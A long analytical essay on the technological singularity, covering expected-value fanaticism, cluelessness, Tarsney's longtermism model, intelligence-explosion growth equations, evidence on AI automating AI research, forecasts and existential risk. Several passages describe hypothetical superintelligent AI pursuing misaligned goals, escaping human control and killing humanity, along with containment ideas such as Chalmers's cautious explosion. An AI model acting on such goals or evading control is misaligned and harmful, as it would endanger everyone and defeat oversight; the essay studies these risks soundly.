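In Wilkinson's main example, you have $2,000 to give away. You can pay for bednets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or fund research into whether minds in the distant future could run on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives, so it has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson shares the intuition that choosing the research is wrong, but argues that avoiding this conclusion is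 worse.

Wilkinson first asks us to compare saving one life for certain with saving 10 billion lives with probability 0.999999. Nearly everyone would choose the 10 billion. We can then repeatedly reduce the probability by the same proportion in exchange for a vastly larger number of lives. Each trade looks excellent. After about 14 million of them, the probability of saving anyone is below 1 in a million, and if every trade was an improvement and betterness is transitive, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who accepts transitivity but rejects that conclusion has to say that at some point no increase in the number of lives, however large, makes up for reducing the probability by one millionth of its value. Wilkinson admits that some people will find this easy to accept.

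His other main argument concerns events that nobody can affect. One way to avoid fanaticism is to give each additional life less weight as the total value of the world rises. But then the choice between two charities can depend on how much value the world already contains. A donor might have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to buy bednets, even though neither charity could affect those lives. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended a version of this argument against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

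He also gives evidence that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. This matters for Chalmers's argument because someone who feels that a 1 per cent chance of a singularity can be ignored may be making the same mistake. The experiments are much weaker evidence about intuitions on chances of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which no experiment can test.

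Wilkinson is less convincing in his reply to Bradley Monton, who argued that long shots are a bad policy for people who live only once and will never make enough bets for their luck to average out. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so across all of them even long shots will eventually pay off. Averages are reliable when bets are largely independent, as when donors back unrelated projects. But everyone who works on the singularity is betting on the same event, and if it never comes, they all lose.

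### Cluelessness

The share has been positive so far, but it could also be negative, because well-meant work might make a bad outcome more likely. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves starts from the fact that people can't predict most consequences of any action when they have to decide, and distinguishes simple from complex sources of this problem.

A driver who stops for a pedestrian also delays the people in the cars behind him. Getting home later may change which children they conceive, and one of those children may have a tyrant among her descendants. But stopping is just as likely to prevent a tyrant as far as the driver can tell, so he can treat the two possibilities as cancelling out and decide on the effects he can foresee. The philosopher James Lenman thought that this simple kind of ignorance was a serious difficulty for moral theories that judge acts by their consequences, but Greaves argues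 that it is not.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are good reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Work on the singularity often faces this problem. I. J. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which is a reason to hurry, but the risk of building one with the wrong values is a reason to slow down. A ban on research might give people more time to prepare or, as Vinge expected, ensure that somebody else builds the machine first. Methods for making machines obey could prevent accidents but also help a dictator. We cannot assume that these effects cancel out, because they have different causes and sizes.

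Suppose the $1 million programme will change the probability of disaster by 1 in 100,000, but we do not know in which direction. If it is 60 per cent likely to help, its expected value is 0.6 × 8,000 − 0.4 × 8,000, or 1,600 lives saved; if it is 40 per cent likely to help, the expected result is 1,600 lives lost. Someone whose evidence only narrows the probability to between 40 and 60 per cent cannot say whether the programme's expected effect is to save lives or lose them.

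If we spent the money on health instead, the long-term effects would also be hard to predict. The children whom the supplements save will grow up, have children of their own, vote and start companies, and the consequences will go on for as long as those of any research programme. Greaves worries that perhaps we never have the faintest idea which of two actions will turn out better overall. Supplements do have one clear advantage, since we can be confident about their effects over the next few years. If we set aside everything we cannot foresee, those effects remain, and the research programme may have no foreseeable benefits to weigh against them.

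### Steering towards something nobody can foresee

Vinge's claim that events past the singularity cannot be foreseen looks like an extreme form of cluelessness. If he is right, it is hard to see how anyone could steer them. Yet in *The Coming Technological Singularity* he thought that people could still make things happen "in ways that are less inimical than others". To choose those ways, people have to know something about how the start of a singularity affects what follows.

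They may know enough if they can predict the future's general direction, even if they can't predict its details. When a chess champion plays a beginner, the audience can predict that the champion will win without predicting her moves, because they know what she is trying to do. Chalmers applies similar reasoning to machines. If the first advanced systems value scientific progress and build successors that value it too, we can expect a great deal of scientific progress without knowing what the discoveries will be. The prediction fails if the values change along the way. Chalmers imagines a system that has to build a powerful successor to deal with a crisis and has no time to get the successor's values right.

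Some goals need even less foresight, and the most useful is to keep options open. Suppose a society must choose between two permanent ways of living with superintelligent machines. One is worth 100 and the other is worth nothing, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing now has an expected value of 50. Suppose instead that waiting loses 10 in value but allows study that gives the society an 80 per cent chance of choosing correctly. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 10, or 70. People can see that waiting is better without being able to describe life under either arrangement.

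Chalmers's proposal for a "cautious intelligence explosion" would keep options open. Designers would give the first human-level systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, and people would study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. Designers might also start with machines that answer questions and have no goals, although Chalmers doubts that developers would stop there for long. He thinks a cautious explosion might improve the odds but is very far from foolproof, and that commercial and military competition could lead developers to skip the precautions.

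Even this strategy needs some foresight. People have to recognise an irreversible step before they take it, and they have to leave any option they keep open to someone able to use it well. There is little reason to believe the strong version of Vinge's claim, which would mean that nobody could know even this much and that Chalmers's argument fails. Much of what superintelligent machines do will surprise us, but we may still be able to know something in advance about which of them are dangerous.

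### Tarsney's model

Even if people manage to steer events, the effect may not last. Tarsney set out to test whether the importance of the far future grows faster than our ability to influence it shrinks. He had reason to doubt that it does, since expert forecasters often do little better than chance, forecasts get less accurate over longer periods, and hardly anyone in history has correctly predicted what effects an action would have centuries later.

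Tarsney's model compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health spending saves about 333 people, who each gain the equivalent of 30 years in full health, for a total of 10,000 healthy years. The alternative is to spend the money on reducing threats to humanity's survival, which slightly raises the probability that civilisation will still exist in 1,000 years. He counts only the benefits of the second option that come after that date.

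To estimate the rise in probability, Tarsney supposes that humanity could improve its chances of survival by at least 1 percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for 1,000 years. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year for 1,000 years would put in 10¹⁶ hours. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours, which is 2 × 10⁻¹² of the total. Multiplying that share by the 1-point improvement (0.01) gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion. Tarsney intends this as a very low estimate, since early hours spent on a neglected problem should achieve more than the average hour.

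Later events, which Tarsney calls "nullifying events", can cancel the benefit. A war might destroy the civilisation that the money had saved. Or if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place, so saving humanity made less difference than it seemed. If nullifying events happen at an average rate of r per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, this probability is 37 per cent after 1,000 years and less than 0.005 per cent after 10,000.

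In the version of the model in which humanity never settles other stars, it goes on producing 6 billion healthy years annually for up to 500 million years. The expected value of the $1 million is

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ × ∫ e^(−rt) dt,

where the integral runs from 0 to 500 million years. The first two numbers multiply to 0.00012, so the money buys 0.00012 healthy years for each year that its effect lasts. To match the 10,000 healthy years from public health, the effect has to last about 83 million years on average. This requires fewer than about 1.2 nullifying events every 100 million years. Tarsney thinks that the evolution of another intelligent species might break this limit by itself.

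In the other version, people start settling the stars 1,000 years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time, and each star supports 300 million people on average. Spending on survival then beats public health if nullifying events happen less than about once every 7,400 years (0.000135 a year). Spending $1 million on public health yields 10,000 healthy years. Tarsney's results for the same amount spent on survival, converted into healthy years, are as follows.

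| Average time between nullifying events | Humanity stays near the Sun | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 years | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 100,000 years | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 million years | 120 | 470 billion |

Nobody knows which row is right. Tarsney is fairly confident that nullifying events will happen less than once a century, but he cannot rule out that they are so rare that they are negligible. One reason is that plausible estimates of how often intelligent life arises in the universe differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude.

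Tarsney deals with this by averaging over the possibilities, using probabilities he considers cautious. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that nullifying events happen no more than once in a million years. These assumptions alone make spending on survival worth about 470,000 healthy years, 47 times as much as spending on public health. But almost all of that value comes from a scenario with a probability of 1 in a million, and the money has only a 1 in 50 trillion chance of affecting whether humanity survives to enjoy it. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is strong for people who are willing to maximise expected value however small the probabilities. For everyone else, it may depend on whether more optimistic estimates are correct.

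He also mentions that a civilisation might last for millions of years but drift between good and bad periods, so that on average its survival would be worth very little. His model does not include this possibility.

Tarsney's estimates also provide a check on the three-factor calculation. A chance of 0.1 and a share of 1 in 100,000 give $1 million a 1 in a million chance of preventing a disaster. That is 50 million times his deliberately low estimate and ten times the most optimistic figure he cites, a 1 in 10 million chance implied by an estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. With 8 billion lives at stake, a 1 in 10 million chance is worth 800 lives, still more than the 333 from public health. The more pessimistic figures he cites, for work on engineered diseases, range from about 6 in 100 trillion to 8 in 10 billion, and the highest of these is worth only about 6 lives. None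 of these figures is specifically about the singularity. They suggest that work on it could do more for people now alive than the best health charities, but only if it is about as effective as optimists believe.

### Study, precaution or top priority

The argument does not depend on tiny probabilities when a singularity is reasonably likely and the people deciding can do a lot about it. Suppose a government believes there is a 0.1 chance of a singularity, and that requiring developers to test their systems would reduce the risk of disaster, if one occurs, by 1 percentage point. The rule then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, which is an expected 8 million lives saved. People already take such odds seriously without a theory of fanaticism. For example, we expect engineers to strengthen a dam that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting.

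Which conclusions follow depends on how many of the five premises hold. The case for studying the singularity needs the fewest, because study is how people would find out whether the others are true. Chalmers admits that thinking about the singularity may not improve the outcome, but points out that nobody can judge this without first thinking about it a good deal.

Suppose a $1 million safety programme has a 1 in 10 chance of saving 8,000 lives in expectation and a 9 in 10 chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 800 lives, so a donor should prefer it to supplements, which would save 333. If a study could first establish whether the programme works, the donor would fund it if it does and buy supplements if it does not. This raises the expected value to 0.1 × 8,000 + 0.9 × 333, or about 1,100 lives. The study is therefore worth about 300 lives, even though it will probably show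 that the programme is useless, and a less reliable study would be worth less.

Still, Chalmers's claim that a 1 per cent chance justifies having a hundred people study the singularity is less obvious than he suggests. If each costs $200,000 a year, the same money would save about 6,700 lives a year through supplements. A 1 per cent chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million, so each year of their work would have to reduce the risk by about one part in 12,000 to save as many lives in expectation, which is a lot to expect. But in practice, a philosopher who gives up studying the singularity will probably study another topic in philosophy, and very few of those could pass this test either.

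Taking precautions also requires knowing which measures are more likely to help than to harm. This is easiest to judge for cheap, reversible measures, such as testing a system before connecting it to the outside world. It is much harder to judge for a long ban on research, which could delay cures for millions of sick people and might leave the technology to less responsible developers.

The singularity should be a top priority only if additional work on it does more good than additional work on anything else. Chalmers did not claim this, and his argument for a hundred people working on it does not extend to a hundred thousand. The first people to work on a neglected problem can take the easiest and most important questions, so each later person will usually add less. Arguing from a small chance to a top priority therefore requires either evidence that each additional person still contributes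 a lot after many have joined, or a willingness to commit a great deal to a very small chance of success.

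## How likely and how fast the transition is

The transition deserves priority only if it has a substantial chance of happening and could move faster than institutions can respond. The standard way to study its speed is with an equation that distinguishes progress that keeps speeding up from progress that fades. Some of the equation's solutions become infinite, but the transition could meet both conditions without machines becoming infinitely capable.

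### The growth equation

Let A be the capability of the best AI systems. The standard model assumes that A grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA^r,

where k sets the overall pace and r determines how much a gain in capability speeds up further gains. If r is between 0 and 1, better AI speeds up progress, but doubling A less than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

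The case r = 2 is easy to solve. With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, the equation is dA/dt = A². Dividing both sides by A² and integrating gives −1/A = t − 1, so

A = 1/(1 − t).

A reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and it grows without limit as t approaches 1. Exponential growth from the same start would reach only about 2.7 by t = 1.

| Value of r | First doubling takes | Second | Third |
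|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population, and the curve became infinite on 13 November 2026 (described in Li, Gao et al., 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). Population growth slowed long before that date. A curve with r above 1 can still describe part of the growth well, and that part might include a very large rise in capability.

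Two forces determine r once AI systems do all the research. More research labour speeds up progress, and economists call the strength of this effect λ. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the rate at which this happens is called β. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to A. The exponent is then r = 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

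The best available estimates put the ratio of λ to β between 1.2 and 1.9. Ho and Whitfill derived them from historical data on three subfields of AI research, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses them. If the ratio stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. However, the data are limited, and many other factors could slow progress.

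### How long one round of improvement takes

The equation assumes that every improvement immediately contributes to further improvement. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a better system before it can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time this takes the generation time and shows that it determines whether A can have a vertical asymptote.

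Suppose progress comes in six-month rounds and each round adds A² to A. If A starts at 1, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two and a half years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date because only finitely many rounds come before it. If each round instead took half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, infinitely many rounds would fit into one year, and A would pass every limit even if each round added only 1.

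A vertical asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on would not shrink fast enough, because their total length is infinite. Li and colleagues confirm part of this result with different equations, in which any fixed delay before deployment prevents A from becoming infinite.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while machines replaced people in the loop, then settle at a new, much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off.

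This matters for institutions with fixed response times. If A had a vertical asymptote, even the fastest institution would eventually fall behind, because at some point capability would rise a millionfold between one decision and the next. If generation times have a minimum, an institution that can act once per generation at least has a chance to respond to each new system.

Courts and elections are much slower than that. Suppose a case takes two years to pass through the courts. If capability doubles every year, it will have grown fourfold by the time of the judgment. If the same progress happens ten times as fast, capability will have doubled 20 times, or grown about a millionfold. It would double 40 times during a four-year parliamentary term. Growth in this example is exponential throughout, so institutions can fall far behind even without an asymptote or continuing acceleration. Ord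 warns that a tenfold speed-up alone would bring many of the dangers of an explosion.

Rules require some delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the American drug regulator's 2020 meeting on the Pfizer vaccine. It took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Courts have notice periods and appeals because people need time to prepare an answer. Faster machines could help lawyers write the answer, but the people affected would still need to understand it.

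Mathematics has already faced a mild version of this problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof, with a computer-checkable version, about when the equations for fluid flow break down. According to Li and colleagues, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for work on these equations, described the problem as apparently settled but said that evaluating the work and assigning credit would take time.

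### AI doing AI research

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) objected that being good at a task is different from being able to make oneself better at it. Programs that used deep learning to recognise speech had not improved deep learning, and people had worked out every improvement to the method. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth.

AI systems now do much of the work that Walsh thought only people were doing. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. These figures measure how much work AI does, which may differ from how much it speeds up progress.

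A more direct test compares how well AI systems and human researchers choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data, and at least two experts attempted each problem. The experts and models could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one chip.

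The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results rose steadily, doubling every 14.6 months throughout the period, so AI's speed at reaching a given result was improving much faster than its ability to reach new ones.

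Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality, and none contained a component new to the published literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this does not show that the models are less original than the experts. The problems came with quick and reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. The test also did not cover deciding which problems are worth solving.

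This is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but not that an intelligence explosion has begun. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not reached the threshold for one, though newer systems are probably approaching it. In a calculation that Jaffe and Sherburn discuss, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the feedback from AI to research at about 0.09 per point on an index of AI capability. A self-sustaining loop would need 0.154. The calculation left out skill at choosing experiments, and including it could push the loop past that threshold if AI directed all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only on the more favourable estimates.

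### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) presents the most thorough philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues against the claim that AI's self-improvement will accelerate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that growth would then stay fast long enough to reach that level.

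Thorstad argues that sustained growth of this kind would be so unusual that it deserves a low probability until its defenders produce strong evidence. Research from 2025 and 2026 provides some evidence for faster progress, but very little about what happens after many rounds of self-improvement, so the objection still applies to confident predictions of an explosion. It is weaker against the argument that even a small chance matters, because Thorstad concludes that nobody should have substantial confidence in the hypothesis, and Chalmers's argument needs only a 1 per cent chance.

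**Good ideas get harder to find.** American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI researchers will face it too. He is right, but the growth equation already includes this effect as β. Progress could still accelerate if research labour grows fast enough to make up for it, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates suggest that it would. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance that such a feedback loop would accelerate progress at roughly even. Thorstad's objection is therefore a reason to doubt that an explosion will happen, but it isn't strong enough to dismiss the possibility.

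**One bottleneck can hold up the whole process.** In Thorstad's example, a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, so the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. This objection is probably the strongest of the five. AI research needs computing power for experiments, and training runs can take three months or more. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Choosing experiments well, as Opus 5.5 did, gets more out of the same computing power but does not remove the limit. Even a tenfold speed-up, though, would be enough to overwhelm a court.

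**Physical limits** guarantee that A never becomes infinite, but they may be far off, so they are a weak objection to a large, finite rise. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them takes more energy and increasingly expensive factories. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that training runs could still grow 10,000-fold before running out of power. They also estimated that language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human uses by adulthood, which leaves a lot of room for better software on existing chips.

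**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. Ord replies that such comparisons depend on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, and a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. *TasteVal* has the same problem, since one measure accelerated and another did not in the same experiments.

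Thorstad invites his opponents to name a better measure, and they have not agreed on one. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months, but Ord points out that this measure could go to infinity just because a system had become perfectly reliable at a narrow range of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds no agreed measure even of how far AI research is automated. This part of the objection still stands, but it does little to reassure a regulator, who has to respond to what systems can do and when, whatever scale researchers use.

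Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's reason for believing that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. Chalmers observed that Alan Turing, though only somewhat more able than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and cannot show that the pattern continues. The rapid improvement in choosing experiments since December 2025 cannot show that such improvement will continue either. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because faster growth at one stage can make up for slow growth at another.

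### A century in a decade

Technology in general could advance much faster even if AI never accelerated its own development. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would probably produce as much technological progress in less than ten years as the past hundred years did. That period would begin soon after AI systems can match the research effort of all human researchers.

The first step is to estimate how much more research effort a tenfold faster pace would take. Researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work, so reaching that pace would take about 21.5 times as much effort. Ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the pace would then require effort to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of the present 4 per cent, a further increase of about 29-fold over ten years. Multiplied together, these give a total increase of roughly 620-fold, or nearly one doubling a year.

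AI research effort has been growing much faster than this. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the computing power used to train the largest models was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these made training more than ten times as effective each year. The computing power available to run the models was growing 2.5-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply 10 by 2.5 to get a 25-fold annual increase in the research AI can do.

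Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running models doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold. After ten years it has grown about ten-million-fold, far more than the 620-fold the calculation required. In the model, this produces more than 300 years of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the scenario still easily exceeds.

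The estimate does not depend on recursive self-improvement, but it assumes that more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic model, in which extra researchers soon have little to do except wait for results. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort makes progress only slightly more than ten times as fast, and they concede that their case is no longer clear if ideas also get harder to find. Progress would also be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials still took years, so a century of progress on average might include much less than a century of progress in medicine.

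To show what such a pace would mean, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War would last about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

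### Forecasts of timing

Chalmers gave human-level AI better than even odds by 2100, but said he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades. Most later forecasts are much earlier. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 of machines that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date was more than 69 years later when the question was about the full automation of labour. Surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about AI, and this one took place before most of the recent progress in automating AI research.

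The forecasts that follow the technology most closely give even earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how quickly automated research would lead to superintelligence. Jaffe and Sherburn ran it with the August 2026 assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its designers, and then entered their own measurements of how fast AI is improving at choosing experiments.

| Forecast | Event | Even odds by |
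|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI | Some time before 2100 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | AI able to do most jobs | 2047 |
| Metaculus forecasting site, February 2025 | First general AI system | Mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 assumptions | Superintelligence | Mid-2030 |
| The same model with the *TasteVal* trend | Superintelligence | Late 2028 |

These events differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable. Jaffe and Sherburn call their result a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend since December 2025 will continue, that it holds in the far larger experiments at leading companies, and that AI is improving as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments.

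A reader can doubt the last two rows and still conclude that the chance is substantial. With Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model gives a 46 per cent chance of superintelligence before 2030. Someone who thinks the model has only a 1 in 10 chance of being roughly right, and that there is no chance of superintelligence by then if it is wrong, should still put the chance at nearly 5 per cent. That is several times Chalmers's 1 per cent, even though it covers only the next few years.

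Many experts expect a large change that falls well short of an explosion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey of experts, the median respondent predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century".

### Fast change without an explosion

If progress became ten times as fast and then stayed at that speed, the most dramatic versions of the case for priority would fail. Machines might take a long time to get as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, if they ever did. Thorstad points out that slower growth gives competitors more time to catch up and everyone more time to learn from earlier systems, so a single project would be less likely to gain control of the world. A developer six months behind the leader would be behind by five years of progress at today's pace, which is a serious disadvantage but a much smaller one than it could be during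 an explosion.

The case based on institutions would be only slightly weaker. A government elected for four years would have to deal with forty years of change before the next election, as if a government elected in 1925 had stayed in office until 1965. Legislators could still correct a bad law after seeing its effects, but the technology might have changed completely by then. Thorstad argues that if powerful AI is far off, people can leave much of the work to later generations, who will know more and probably be richer. That argument was stronger when most forecasts put powerful AI around the middle of the century.

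The size of the speed-up matters more than whether it counts as a singularity. If progress only doubled in speed, a four-year presidential term would include as much change as eight years do now. France coped with seven-year presidential terms until 2002, which suggests that political institutions could handle a speed-up of about that size.

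## Existential risk and the arithmetic of survival

Voters can usually replace a government that handles rapid change badly, and its successor can repair some of the damage, but if the change kills everyone, nobody is left to repair anything. Since about 2000, several writers have argued that this makes the singularity more important than problems that do far more harm today. The strength of their argument depends on how dangerous the transition would be and how long humanity would last if it survived.

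### From the singularity to existential risk

Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the singularity. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what was right. Over the next few years he came to think that a machine could be superintelligent and still pursue almost any goal. It might also improve itself so fast that nobody could stop it, so its designers would have only one chance to get its goals right. The institute turned to the problem of building AI safely, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

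Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named the wider category of danger. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about such risks. He ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability, and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

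In discussing existential risks in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected each new technology to protect people from an earlier one. Nanotechnology would defend against engineered viruses, and AI would defend against runaway nanotechnology. But he could not name a technology that would defend against hostile AI, because a more intelligent opponent would find a way around anything people devised. He hoped that AI developed step by step in an open market would pick up human values.

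In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should come before almost everything else. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. In *The Precipice* (2020), which brought the subject to a wide readership, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. He considered AI whose goals conflict with human interests the largest single risk, at 1 in 10.

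### Three test cases

Extinction is the simplest case of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Killing 99 per cent would be the worst event in history, but not an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Parfit thought killing everyone would be far worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed.

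If a superintelligence killed every human being and kept operating, Earth-originating intelligent life would still exist in the form of the machine. Human extinction would then count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition only if the machine's future were drastically worse than the one people could have had. It clearly would be if the machine turned the solar system into a computer and nobody was left who cared about the results.

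A permanent tyranny might kill few people and still be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom counted a repressive world government if it was permanently stable, but not a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could recover from it. He suggested that a small group might create a permanent tyranny by choosing the goals of the first superintelligence. In a civilisation that lasts a billion years, a thousand years of tyranny would take up only a millionth of its history, but forty generations would live under it. Whether a disaster is existential is therefore a poor measure of how much it matters to its victims.

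Suppose that people gradually choose to upload their minds or raise digital children, and that the last biological human dies content at the age of 110. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, but if the digital minds flourished, this would not be a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. But he did count it as an existential disaster if humanity never moved beyond its present condition. On his view, permanently failing to reach anything like a singularity could be as great a loss as a singularity that went wrong.

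If the digital minds turned out not to be conscious, the same peaceful change would destroy nearly everything people value, even though everyone had consented to it. If machines that were conscious and flourishing replaced humanity by force, that would be a terrible crime, but some people would deny that Earth's potential had been lost. Whether a replacement is an existential catastrophe therefore does not depend on consent. Bostrom admitted that we cannot classify some outcomes without deciding what is desirable, so two people who agree on every forecast can still give different figures for existential risk.

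### Astronomical Waste

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an argument for hurrying. Stars are burning energy that could support people, and every year nobody uses it is a loss. He supposed that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, which makes 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for a century, every century of delay in settling those stars means losing 10²³ possible lives, or about 30 trillion a second. If the stars powered computers running digital minds, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives a century.

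Bostrom concluded that if all possible lives count equally, safety matters much more than the speed of technological progress. Suppose a settled civilisation would last a billion years. Delaying it by one year loses a billionth of its value, whereas raising the probability that it ever exists by one percentage point gains a hundredth. A one-point cut in existential risk is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, and a delay of a century would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than 1 in 10 million.

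This is a strong reason to go through the transition slowly, but only for people who count possible future lives as much as present ones. Almost everyone now alive would be dead after a century's delay, so someone who cares mainly about them would accept much more risk to avoid the delay.

Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers. Ord's risk estimates for everything except AI add up to about 9 per cent over the next century. If that risk is spread evenly, a ten-year delay adds about 0.9 percentage points, so the delay reduces total risk only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that.

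Bostrom's comparison assumes that a civilisation that survives the transition can expect to last a very long time. To have even a 1 in 100 chance of lasting a billion years, it would have to keep its average risk of extinction below about 1 in 2 million per century. Ord's estimate of the risk this century is more than 300,000 times as high.

### What a safer century is worth

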